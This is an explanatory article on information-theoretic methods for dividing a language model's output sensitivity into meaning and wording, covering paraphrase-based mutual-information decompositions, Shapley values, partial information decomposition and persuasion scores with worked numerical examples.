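# Separating meaning from wording in what drives a language model's output

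## What does it mean to divide a text's influence into meaning and wording?

A text classifier is a language model that takes in a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin, but the cast is superb" a 90% chance of being positive. Someone rewrites it as "Not much of a story, though the actors are excellent", which expresses almost the same opinion, but the classifier gives the new version 60%.

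That pair is made up, but the effect is well known. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for rewordings that changed a model's prediction and turned them into general rules. A Stanford NLP Group blog post on that work illustrates one rule with the change from "Great movie!" to "Great film!". Newer systems show the same effect. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026), between 11.5% and 17.7% of AI paraphrases of Yelp reviews received a different sentiment label from the original. For one pairing of classifier and paraphraser, 573 labels out of 5,000 changed, 291 of them from wrong to right and 282 from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore barely changed, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the changed labels.

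Counting switched labels is crude, though. In the made-up example, the model still labels both versions positive, so the count would be zero. A finer measure uses the whole *output distribution*, the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers or classes for a given input. One can then ask how much of the change in that distribution comes from what texts say and how much from how they are worded.

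The main attempt to answer this is by Wang, Gales and Raina (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks*. They call each block of input text with its own role an *element*, such as a film review or an exam passage. Every element has *semantic content*, which is its meaning, and a *linguistic realisation* ("wording" for short), which is the particular text that expresses that meaning. The same content can be worded in many ways. Because content can only be observed through some wording, they treat it as a hidden variable and study it through paraphrases.

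A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the semantic content the same, but the border between meaning and wording is partly a choice. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which share no words and mean the same. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" will also do as paraphrases in many conversations, although the second leaves out the breed. Wahle borrows another example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. Suppose lines a, b and c each join a corner of a triangle to the middle of the opposite side. "The point where a meets b" and "the point where b meets c" then pick out the same point, but they may not have the same meaning. Frege thought that they shared a referent and differed in sense, because they present the point in different ways.

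In practice, researchers often make that choice when they write an instruction for a language model. *TATRA* (2026), a method that rephrases inputs and pools the results, uses prompts that request diverse paraphrases of film-review sentences and include the instruction "Keep tone and sentiment identical." Tone is therefore one of the things to preserve. If an instruction mentioned only the facts, tone could vary, and any effect of tone would then count as an effect of wording.

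### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For classes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. The first version of the review, at 90% positive and 10% negative, has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero.

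Mutual information is the average fall in the entropy of the output once an input variable is known. For example, a fair coin toss could decide which of two reviews goes into a classifier. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 90% for the favourable review and 10% for the hostile one. Before the result of the toss is known, the average output is an even split between positive and negative, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Once the result is known, the entropy is 0.325 nats for either review. The mutual information between the choice of review and the output is the difference, 0.368 nats.

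Now suppose the coin instead chooses between the two wordings of the same favourable review, which give a positive output 90% and 60% of the time. The average output is 75% positive, with an entropy of 0.562 nats, and the two separate entropies average 0.499 nats. The difference, 0.063 nats, is the mutual information. In this toy case, changing the opinion has nearly six times as much influence as changing the wording.

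Mutual information has no connection with being right. A classifier that swapped its two labels every time would score exactly the same.

### Two tasks

Wang and colleagues work mainly with two kinds of task. In *multiple-choice reading comprehension*, the model gets a passage, a question and a set of options, and returns a probability for each option. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, give a simple example from RACE++, a large collection of English exams for Chinese students. The passage describes some friends' clothes and mentions that Mina has a sister called Emma. The question asks for the sister's name, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader can rule out David without looking at the passage, so the question and options already narrow down the answer. Wang and colleagues treat the passage as one element and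 the question with its options as another, since exam writers usually produce the question and options together.

*Sentiment classification* is simpler. The input is one element, such as a review, and the output in the main experiments is two probabilities, one for positive sentiment and one for negative.

Different people care about the two tasks. Exam writers want to know what makes a question hard before it counts towards anyone's grade. They usually find out by placing new, unscored questions in live exams. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) notes that this makes the exams longer and shows candidates questions that the examiners would rather keep secret.

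Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, collected questions on passages from seven kinds of source and found that the passages' source, length and readability had no significant effect on how difficult the questions were. Wang and colleagues object that this comparison did not hold the semantic content fixed. When a readable passage and an unreadable one are about different subjects, comparing them cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject matter.

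They measure models rather than people because collecting human answers to every variant of every passage would cost far too much. To justify the substitution, they rely on Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023). *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* uses a model's option probabilities to predict the share of candidates choosing each option, on questions that at least 100 candidates had answered. The raw predictions were poor. On exams at the advanced C1 level, the model's top answer was correct 56.9% of the time, against 90.3% for the candidates' most popular answer. Adjusting the probabilities with two parameters, fitted separately for each exam level, brought the distributions much closer. At C1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 3.87 to 0.44. But Liusie and colleagues fitted the parameters on the same questions they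 tested, and one parameter moves probability directly onto the correct answer, so it needs the answer key. A model's sensitivity to wording is therefore only indirect evidence about what candidates find hard.

Users of sentiment classifiers simply want two ways of saying the same thing to get the same answer. Wang and colleagues treat this as the ideal for the task, but they cite earlier work that gives reason to doubt it. In that work, systems that saw only a text's stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") could still identify its sentiment.

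### Where the approach came from

The idea comes partly from experiments that remove part of a model's input and measure how well it still performs. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) replaced either the question or the passage with random material. Models with only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, an artificial reading test. On SQuAD, where the model must pick the answer out of a Wikipedia paragraph, a model with only the question scored 4 out of 100, against 79 with both. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) tried twelve ways of damaging the input across ten datasets. On average, a model kept 89.2% of its original score when only the content words of the passage were left, and 78.5% when the words of each sentence were shuffled.

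Deleting or shuffling parts of a text shows what a model can do without, but it can't separate meaning from wording. Deleting a passage removes both, and shuffling its words can change its meaning, as when "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog."

In their 2022 work on world knowledge, Liusie and colleagues used entropies as well as scores. They trained one system with passages and one without. On RACE++, the system without passages got 57% right, compared with 85% for the full system and 25% for guessing. For each question, they then calculated how far the entropy fell when the passage was available, as an approximation to mutual information. Entropy also tracked how well people did without the passage. Three graduate students got 92% on the 100 questions where the passage-free system had the lowest entropy, and 32% on the 100 where it had the highest. On a few questions, the passage raised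 the entropy. Liusie and colleagues attributed this to imperfect models, but it can also happen with perfect ones, because only the average fall has to be zero or more. A passage that contradicts a confident guess can leave a reader less sure. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, extended the experiments to partial passages and listening tests.

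Subtracting entropies has a separate history in research on model uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over possible settings of its weights rather than a single setting, and each setting gives its own prediction for the same input. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) takes the entropy of the overall prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the predictions from individual settings. The difference is the mutual information between the output and the weights.

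Suppose the average prediction is an even split between two classes. If every setting predicts an even split, the remainder is zero. The input is ambiguous, and more training data won't reduce the entropy. If half the settings are nearly certain of one class and the other half are nearly certain of the other class, almost all the entropy comes from disagreement between settings, which more data can reduce. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) sets out the same decomposition for classifiers.

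The underlying identity is much older than these uses, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), and is still widely used. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) relies on it but notes that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated. The same caution applies to meaning and wording, because the subtraction always yields two numbers that add up to the total, whether or not they actually measure meaning and wording.

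Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, used mutual information to choose prompts for a language model without changing the model itself. For each of eight datasets, they wrote 20 prompt templates (stock phrasings with a slot for the data) and picked the one with the highest mutual information between input and output. This method needs no correct answers. On the largest model, the chosen template closed, on average, 90% of the gap between the accuracy of a typical template and that of the best one. They noted that prompts that seem to mean the same thing can produce substantially different output distributions. However, they aimed to find a good wording and did not measure how much of the output depends on wording overall.

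Wang and colleagues combined these lines of work. They too keep the model fixed and treat the text as variable, but they add a layer by treating each text as one wording of a hidden content and using a large language model to generate other wordings. They then subtract entropies at each layer to split an element's influence on the output into *semantic influence*, which comes from its content, and *linguistic influence*, which is what the wording adds once the content is known.

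### When wording ought to matter

Whether wording should influence a model's output depends on the task. A sentiment classifier should not change its verdict because a reviewer wrote "film" instead of "movie". But if a model predicts the marks of an examiner who grades essays for style, wording is part of what it should judge. It should give different marks to two essays that make the same points if one is better written.

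Some reading comprehension questions depend on a passage's wording or its division into paragraphs. One Cambridge exam question, which Liusie and colleagues reproduce, asks what point the writer makes "in the first paragraph" about being a cartoonist. Other questions ask what a particular word in paragraph 2 means. Paraphrasing the passage may remove the word or merge the paragraphs, so that the question no longer has an answer. It is then appropriate for a model's output to change.

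Wang and colleagues leave such questions out because their method assumes that a question still makes sense after someone rewords the passage. Their filter removes questions that combine a number, one of the words "word", "sentence" or "paragraph", and the verb "refer to" or "mean", which make up about 6.2% of the questions in RACE++. Read literally, the pattern would not catch the cartoonist question, which contains neither verb. Some legitimate dependence on wording may therefore remain in the linguistic influence they measure for reading comprehension.

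## How is the influence of each part of the input measured?

Wang and colleagues start with the *total influence*, the mutual information between the output and the whole input. Let $X$ be a random input from a dataset and $Y$ the model's answer. Write $P(y|x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ given input $x$, and $P(y)$ for the average of that probability over all inputs. Mutual information is then

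$$I(Y;X) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y P(y|x)\,\ln\frac{P(y|x)}{P(y)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over inputs. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one output distribution from the average one. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The term with $\ln P(y|x)$ is minus the average entropy of the outputs. In the other term, averaging over inputs turns $P(y|x)$ into $P(y)$, which leaves the entropy of the average output. So

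$$I(Y;X) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_x[P(y|x)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(P(y|x))\big]$$

or, in words, the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the outputs. The total is zero when every input produces the same distribution. It can't exceed the entropy of an even split, which is 1.386 nats for four options.

The size of the total depends on how confident the model is, so Wang and colleagues calibrate their models first. They divide the model's raw score for each option by a single number, the temperature, before the scores are converted into probabilities. The temperature is chosen so that the model's average top probability equals its accuracy. Dividing by it keeps the ranking of the options the same but can change the influence a lot. In the earlier example of a coin that picks a favourable or a hostile review, 90% confidence gave a mutual information of 0.368 nats. A temperature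 of 2 would lower the confidence to 75% and the mutual information to 0.131 nats, without changing the labels.

For reading comprehension, the order of the options also affects the measured influence. Wang and colleagues rearrange every question so that the correct option comes first. A model that answered every question correctly and with certainty would therefore give the same output each time, and its total influence would be zero. If the correct answers were spread evenly over four positions, the same model would score the maximum of 1.386 nats. With the correct option always first, the total mostly reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty for the model. This is useful to exam writers, but a low total doesn't mean that the model ignores the text.

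### Passage and question

Let $C$ be the passage and $Q$ the question with its options. The chain rule for mutual information divides the total between them:

$$I(Y;C,Q) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;Q|C)$$

The rule follows from subtracting entropies in two steps. Learning the passage lowers the entropy of the answer from $H(Y)$ to $H(Y|C)$ on average, and then learning the question lowers it further to $H(Y|C,Q)$. The first drop is the passage's influence, and the second is the question's.

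Suppose an exam has two passages with two questions each, and every question has one right and one wrong option. A model gives the right option probabilities of 95% and 85% on the first passage's questions, and 70% and 30% on the second's. The average over all four questions is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The averages for the two passages are 90% and 50%, and their entropies average 0.509 nats. The entropies of the four separate outputs average 0.461 nats. The passage's influence is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats and the question's is 0.509 − 0.461 = 0.048 nats, so the passage accounts for 68% of the total influence.

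The passage's influence here, $I(Y;C)$, comes from one passage having easier questions than the other. If both passages had the same mix of easy and hard questions, this influence would be zero, even if nobody could answer any of the questions without reading the passage. Experiments that delete the passage and keep the question, such as those of Liusie and colleagues, instead measure what the passage adds once the question is known, which is closer to $I(Y;C|Q)$.

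Wang and colleagues put the passage first because an exam writer chooses some content, words it as a passage, and then writes questions for that passage. A question about the name of Mina's sister makes no sense beside a passage about volcanoes. The other order would also create an arithmetical problem if every question belonged to only one passage, because the question would then identify the passage. In the example, the question's influence would be the full 0.150 nats, and the passage's would be zero.

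Even with the passage first, the calculation treats the questions about a passage as independent samples of what someone might ask. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a writer may have planned them as a set. A writer who deliberately mixes easy and hard questions would raise the question's influence.

### When the order changes the answer

The chain rule holds in either order, but each element's share can depend entirely on the order. Suppose $Y$ is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, so it is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one bit leaves $Y$ as uncertain as before, so whichever bit comes first has no influence. The second bit then determines $Y$, so its influence is the full 0.693 nats.

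The same can happen with text. Suppose one element is a statement that is either true or false, and the other is either an instruction to answer "yes" if the statement is true or an instruction to answer "yes" if it is false. If all four combinations are equally common and the model follows the instruction, the two elements together determine the answer, but neither alone helps predict it.

The opposite happens when two elements repeat each other. If both contain the same bit and $Y$ equals that bit, the first element has all the influence and the second has none. Wang and colleagues generally measure an element's influence as $I(Y;X_j)$, which in effect puts each element first in turn. The influences then add up to zero in the exclusive-or case and to twice the total for the two copies. For reading comprehension, they avoid this problem by measuring the question's influence as $I(Y;Q|C)$.

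The order of the subtraction affects only how much influence is assigned to each part of the input, and the model's outputs stay the same. Moving the question above the passage in the prompt is a different test, because it can change the outputs.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a review's position changes its influence. A model was given nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, then asked to rate the film from 0 to 9. The negative review moved through all ten positions while the positive ones stayed in the same order. In four sizes of the model Qwen-2.5, the negative review shifted probability away from the top rating more when it came first or last than when it was in the middle. Reordering the chain rule could not have revealed this effect. The effect did not appear in the ratings the models chose, and it was absent in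 another model, Gemma 7B.

### Averaging over the orders

One remedy is to calculate each element's influence in every possible order and take the average. The result is the element's Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. With two elements, the value for the passage is

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[I(Y;C) + I(Y;C|Q)\big]$$

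and the question's value has the same form. The two values always add up to the total, and neither element has an advantage from its position.

In the exclusive-or case, each bit has a value of 0.347 nats. Each of two identical copies also has a value of 0.347 nats, so the average doesn't distinguish elements that only work together from elements that duplicate each other. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of elements. Three elements have six orders and five have 120, but many orders share terms, so only one quantity needs to be estimated for each subset of the elements.

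Averaging over the two orders has a deeper problem for exams. Half of the average comes from the order in which the question precedes the passage, and in that order the question gets all the credit because it reveals the passage. In the toy exam, averaging would give the passage 0.051 nats and the question 0.099 nats, so the question would appear to matter about twice as much as the passage, the reverse of the result with the passage first. Averaging is reasonable when neither element comes before the other, as with two reviews of the same film. When people write one element in response to the other, the fixed order is easier to interpret.

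### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

A more informative remedy keeps overlap and cooperation apart. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced *partial information decomposition*, which divides what two inputs $A$ and $B$ reveal about an output into four parts. Redundancy $R$ is available from either input. The unique parts $U_A$ and $U_B$ are available from only one of them, and synergy $S$ is available only from both together. The parts satisfy

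$$I(Y;A) = R + U_A, \qquad I(Y;B) = R + U_B$$

$$I(Y;A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S$$

The influence of $A$ is $R + U_A$ when it comes first and $U_A + S$ when it comes second. The difference is $R - S$, redundancy minus synergy, which has the older name co-information. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) credits Williams and Beer with showing this equivalence. If $A$ has the same influence in both orders, the elements may still not act separately, because redundancy and synergy may cancel.

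The table below compares the methods on the three toy cases. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for $A$, which is the passage in the exam. All values are in nats.

| Method | Exclusive-or | Two copies of one bit | Toy exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $A$ first | 0 / 0.693 | 0.693 / 0 | 0.102 / 0.048 |
| $B$ first | 0.693 / 0 | 0 / 0.693 | 0 / 0.150 |
| Shapley values | 0.347 / 0.347 | 0.347 / 0.347 | 0.051 / 0.099 |
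| Redundancy | 0 | 0.693 | 0.102 |
| Unique parts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.048 |
| Synergy | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

In the exam, all of the passage's influence is redundant, because the question reveals which passage it belongs to.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so researchers have to define redundancy before they can calculate the other three. Williams and Beer defined it as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two inputs provide about each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that this definition does not fully capture what redundancy means, and proposed a geometric measure instead.

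Williams and Beer's definition can count unrelated inputs as redundant. Suppose $Y$ reports the results of two independent coin tosses. Each toss reveals 0.693 nats about $Y$, so the definition gives a redundancy of 0.693 nats, although the tosses have nothing in common. An extra rule, the identity axiom, fixes this by requiring the redundancy in such a report to equal the mutual information between the two inputs, which is zero here. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no general scheme can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every part at zero or above. A case with three inputs linked by exclusive-or is enough to cause the conflict, according to *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015). The number of parts also grows rapidly with the number of inputs, from 4 for two inputs to 18 for three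 and 166 for four.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) applied the decomposition to text in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*. They took 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises, and tested how much the premises helped a language model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, predict the wording of the claim. The model computed the claim's probability with neither premise, with each one alone and with both. They defined information as the gain in log-probability, measured in bits per token (a token is a word or piece of a word, and a bit is 0.693 nats), and redundancy as the smaller of the two single-premise gains. This definition of redundancy is simple, but it has the same problem with two independent coin tosses.

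Redundancy averaged 0.63 bits per token, synergy 0.32, and the two unique parts 0.20 and 0.19. In one of the more redundant examples, the claim was that dancing is important in every culture. One premise was about dancing as a sign of civilisation, and another was about dancing as entertainment. To check the program, Goodall and colleagues also trained small models on logical operations with known answers. Exclusive-or produced more than 0.8 bits of synergy and almost no redundancy, as expected.

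The results for real text are harder to trust, especially those for synergy. When Goodall and colleagues replaced the premises with premises from other essays, synergy rose to 0.51 bits. They explain that unrelated premises help little individually, so the definition counts any remaining gain as synergy. A high synergy therefore doesn't show that two premises combine to support a claim. Redundancy was more reliable in this test, dropping from 0.63 to 0.12 bits.

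The choice of method also changed the results. Using a different definition of redundancy reduced the synergy of the real premises to 0.15 bits. Hiding a premise from the model's attention, instead of deleting it, made the average synergy slightly negative (−0.09). Goodall and colleagues attribute this to the longer input, which shifts the position of the claim, and they prefer deletion for independent texts. Results also varied by model, with redundancy about twice as large as synergy in LLaMA but synergy about seven times as large as redundancy in Phi-3-mini.

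Goodall and colleagues explain that they call their method *semantic* partial information decomposition because it uses a language model trained on meaningful text. The method measures how much a premise helps predict a claim, and it counts that help equally whether it comes from supporting the claim or from using the same words. The decomposition shows how elements relate to each other, but separating meaning from wording within one element requires paraphrases.

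### Scores for one context

Total influence is an average over a dataset, so it says nothing about which particular texts move a model. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a score for a single text. They place a context $c$, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", before a query $q$ about Slovenia's capital. The *persuasion score* of the context is the KL divergence

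$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a|c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a|c,q)}{p(a|q)}$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. The *susceptibility score* of the query is the average of this score over contexts:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q) = I(C;A\,|\,q)$$

Susceptibility is thus a total influence for one fixed query. The second equality requires $p(a|q)$ to be the average answer distribution over all the contexts, as Du and colleagues define it. If $p(a|q)$ were instead the model's answer distribution with no context, the average score would be at least as large as the mutual information, and usually larger.

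For a single context, the persuasion score can also differ from the fall in entropy. Suppose the average answer is 90% "yes" and a context turns it into 90% "no". The entropy stays the same, so the fall is zero, but the persuasion score is 1.758 nats. The score is never negative, whereas the fall in entropy can be. The two quantities have the same average over all contexts.

Du and colleagues tested the scores on 122 relations, such as a country's capital or a university's alumni, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation they used 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, and 600 contexts. A third of the contexts stated a fact plainly, a third stated it with emphasis and a third denied it. They tested six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To save computation, they looked only at the probabilities for the next token, so they could not distinguish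 between answers that begin with the same token.

Contexts that mentioned the entity in the query were more persuasive than contexts that didn't. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95% to 100% of the relations with open questions, and for 83% to 100% with yes-no questions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible to context than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and for 61 with yes-no questions. This fits the idea that a model relies more on what it learned in training when the entity is familiar.

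A check against the model's actual answers gave weaker support. Contexts that changed the answer to agree with them should have higher persuasion scores than contexts that left it unchanged. The difference was significant for 59% of the relations when the questions were open, but only 34% when they were yes–no questions. This may be partly because the score measures the size of a change in any direction, including one that makes the model more certain of its original answer.

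Du and colleagues also checked whether the scores depended on how they worded the query. For yes–no questions, they compared forms such as "Is Slovenia's capital Ljubljana?" and "Is Ljubljana the capital of Slovenia?", and the scores varied very little. The scores varied more for open queries, where one form was a question and the other an unfinished sentence, "The capital of Slovenia is". The unfinished sentence can continue in more ways ("a beautiful city", for example), so the two forms are not quite equivalent. This check tests whether the scores are stable, but with only two forms of each kind, it does not show how much wording matters in general.

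Sampling 600 contexts takes 600 runs of the model for each query. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sampling with a calculation based on Fisher information, which here measures how sharply the answer probabilities respond to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the query inside the model. The calculation was about 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts. For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation between the two methods' results was 0.76 on open queries and 0.47 on yes-no queries.

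Liu and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of familiarity with the fast method. They found well-known entities just as susceptible as obscure ones, though they say approximation error could be responsible. The method uses no set of contexts and relies on an assumption about how contexts move the representation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has no theoretical basis. Real sentences about Slovenia may well move the representation differently from small numerical changes.

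### Adding a direction

A KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the answers change, but not which answers become more likely. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about Austria's official language. The options are German, English, French and Tagalog, and the model initially gives each a probability of 25%. One context moves all the probability to German and another moves it all to English. The persuasion score is 1.386 nats in both cases, even if both contexts were meant to persuade the model that the answer is German.

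Their *targeted persuasion score* compares the answers with a target distribution $\sigma$, which the researcher chooses:

$$\rho = W\big(p(\cdot|q),\sigma\big) - W\big(p(\cdot|c,q),\sigma\big)$$

Here $p(\cdot|q)$ is the model's output without the context. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, where each kind of move has a set weight. A positive score means that the context moved the output closer to the target. In the simplest version, moving probability onto the target answer has weight 1 and every other move has weight 0, so the score is the rise in the target's probability. In the Austrian example, the score is 0.75 when the output shifts to German and −0.25 when it shifts to English.

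Other versions of the score can take into account how similar the answers are. For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance between two ratings as their difference divided by 9. If the target is 9 and a review moves a model from being certain of a 3 to being certain of a 7, the score is the drop in distance to the target, 6/9 − 2/9 = 0.44. The simplest version would give zero, because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed. For answers in words, they use a numerical measure of how close the meanings are.

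If a measure records the direction of each shift, shifts towards and away from the target cancel in the average. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a model rated sentences from British party manifestos on a scale from left to right. Adding detailed definitions to the prompt moved its ratings towards the experts' by an average of only 0.011 on social policy and 0.016 on economic policy, where 1 is the largest possible shift, although the ratings of individual sentences moved much more in both directions.

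The score also needs a finite list of answers, a target and a set of prices, and the result depends on all of them. Its average is not a mutual information, so researchers cannot use the chain rule to divide influence into shares. They can use the score to compare how two wordings affect a chosen answer, but the split into semantic and linguistic influence still relies on entropies.

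## How do paraphrases separate meaning from wording?

Let $S$ be the semantic content of a text, $X$ its wording and $Y$ the model's answer. Wang and colleagues divide the text's influence with the equation

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S)$$

The first term on the right is the semantic influence, and the second is the linguistic influence. The semantic share is the semantic influence divided by the sum of the two.

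The equation depends on the fact that the content affects the model's output only through the wording. If two people mean different things by the same sentence, the model's output distribution is still the same for both. In symbols, $P(y|x,s) = P(y|x)$.

The proof applies the chain rule to $S$ and $X$ in both orders:

$$I(Y;S,X) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;X|S)$$

$$I(Y;S,X) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;S|X)$$

The last term, $I(Y;S|X)$, is the information the content adds about the answer once we have the text. Given the text, knowing the content doesn't change the output distribution, so this term is zero. Removing it and setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the equation above.

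Neither influence can be negative, so the semantic share always lies between 0 and 100%. The proof would fail if the model could also get the content from outside $X$. For example, the input might include the reviewer's star rating while the analysis counted only the review as $X$.

The proof does not require $S$ to be a meaning. $S$ could be the length of the text or its author's home town, because these also affect the model's output only through the text. The first term would be zero if $S$ put every text in the same group, and the second would be zero if it put each text in its own group. Because the proof holds for any grouping, a semantic share of 90% is not evidence that the groups are meanings. Whether they are depends on how researchers form them, and Wang and colleagues use paraphrases.

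### From paraphrases to two numbers

For sentiment classification, the procedure has five steps:

1. Take a text from the dataset and generate several paraphrases of it.
2. Run the classifier on each paraphrase and keep the whole output distribution.
3. Average the distributions of the paraphrases of each text.
4. Average the results over all the texts.
5. Calculate the entropies at each level and subtract.

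Suppose there are $n$ texts and text $i$ has $m$ paraphrases. Write $p_{ij}$ for the output distribution on paraphrase $j$ of text $i$, $\bar p_i$ for the average over that text's paraphrases, and $\bar p$ for the average over all texts. The estimates are

$$\text{semantic influence} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\bar p_i)$$

$$\text{linguistic influence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\bar p_i) - \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} H(p_{ij})$$

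The average $\bar p_i$ roughly approximates $P(y|s)$, the output for a given content, because each text has only a few paraphrases.

For example, suppose two reviews have two paraphrases each. The classifier's probabilities of a positive review are 0.95 and 0.85 for the paraphrases of review A, and 0.20 and 0.10 for those of review B.

| Output | Positive probability | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
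| A, first paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.199 |
| A, second paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.423 |
| B, first paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| B, second paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Mean for A | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| Mean for B | 0.15 | 0.423 |
| Overall mean | 0.525 | 0.692 |

The average entropy is 0.374 nats for the two review means and 0.362 nats for the four separate outputs. The semantic influence is therefore 0.692 − 0.374 = 0.318 nats, and the linguistic influence is 0.374 − 0.362 = 0.012 nats. The semantic share is about 96%.

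The linguistic influence is the average of the two reviews' figures, 0.014 nats for A and 0.010 for B. In both reviews, the probabilities for the paraphrases differ by ten percentage points, but this gap produces a larger figure for A, where the probabilities are closer to certainty.

The sizes of the two terms depend on how the same four outputs are grouped. Suppose the first paraphrase of each review is in simple English and the second is in academic English. Grouping the outputs by reading level would put 0.95 with 0.20 and 0.85 with 0.10. The group means would be 0.575 and 0.475, and their entropies would average 0.687 nats. The first term would fall to 0.005 nats and the second would rise to 0.325, with the total still at 0.330. The first term would now measure the influence of reading level, and the second would include the influence of the reviewers' opinions.

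### Passages with several questions

Reading comprehension needs one more average, because the output depends on a question as well as a passage. Wang and colleagues run every question about a passage on every paraphrase of it. They then calculate four entropies:

- $H_1$ is the entropy of the average over everything.
- $H_2$ is the entropy of the average over one passage's paraphrases and questions, averaged over passages.
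- $H_3$ is the entropy of the average over the questions for one paraphrase, averaged over paraphrases and passages.
- $H_4$ is the average entropy of the separate outputs.

The passage's semantic influence is $H_1 - H_2$, its linguistic influence is $H_2 - H_3$, and the question's influence is $H_3 - H_4$. The three add up to the total influence, $H_1 - H_4$. If $H_3$ were not averaged over questions, differences between easy and hard questions would count as an effect of the passage's wording.

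This average can also hide an effect of wording. Suppose a passage has two paraphrases and two questions, and each question has one right and one wrong option. The model gives the right options probabilities of 90% and 50% on the first paraphrase, and 50% and 90% on the second. Rewording the passage changes each probability by 40 percentage points, but the average over the questions is 70% for both paraphrases, so the linguistic influence is zero. The whole effect is counted as the question's influence, which is 0.102 nats.

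One could instead measure the effect of wording separately for each question and average the results, which here also gives 0.102 nats. This average can never be smaller than $H_2 - H_3$, because every paraphrase comes with the same questions. The published linguistic influences for reading comprehension therefore show only whether rewording a passage makes its questions easier or harder as a set. They can understate how much rewording changes the answers to individual questions.

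The procedure also takes many runs of the model. The RACE++ test set has 1,007 passages with an average of 3.7 questions each, so eight paraphrases per passage require about 30,000 runs.

### Making the paraphrases

Wang and colleagues generated their paraphrases with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. They wanted a broad range of wordings, so they asked for versions at eight reading levels, from professional to fifth grade (ages 10 to 11). They took this method from Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales (2023), who proposed it in *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?*

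The levels correspond to bands of the Flesch reading-ease score:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means an easier text. A text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 87, which is easy. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 29, which is very difficult. The score depends only on these lengths, so shuffling the words within each sentence would not change it.

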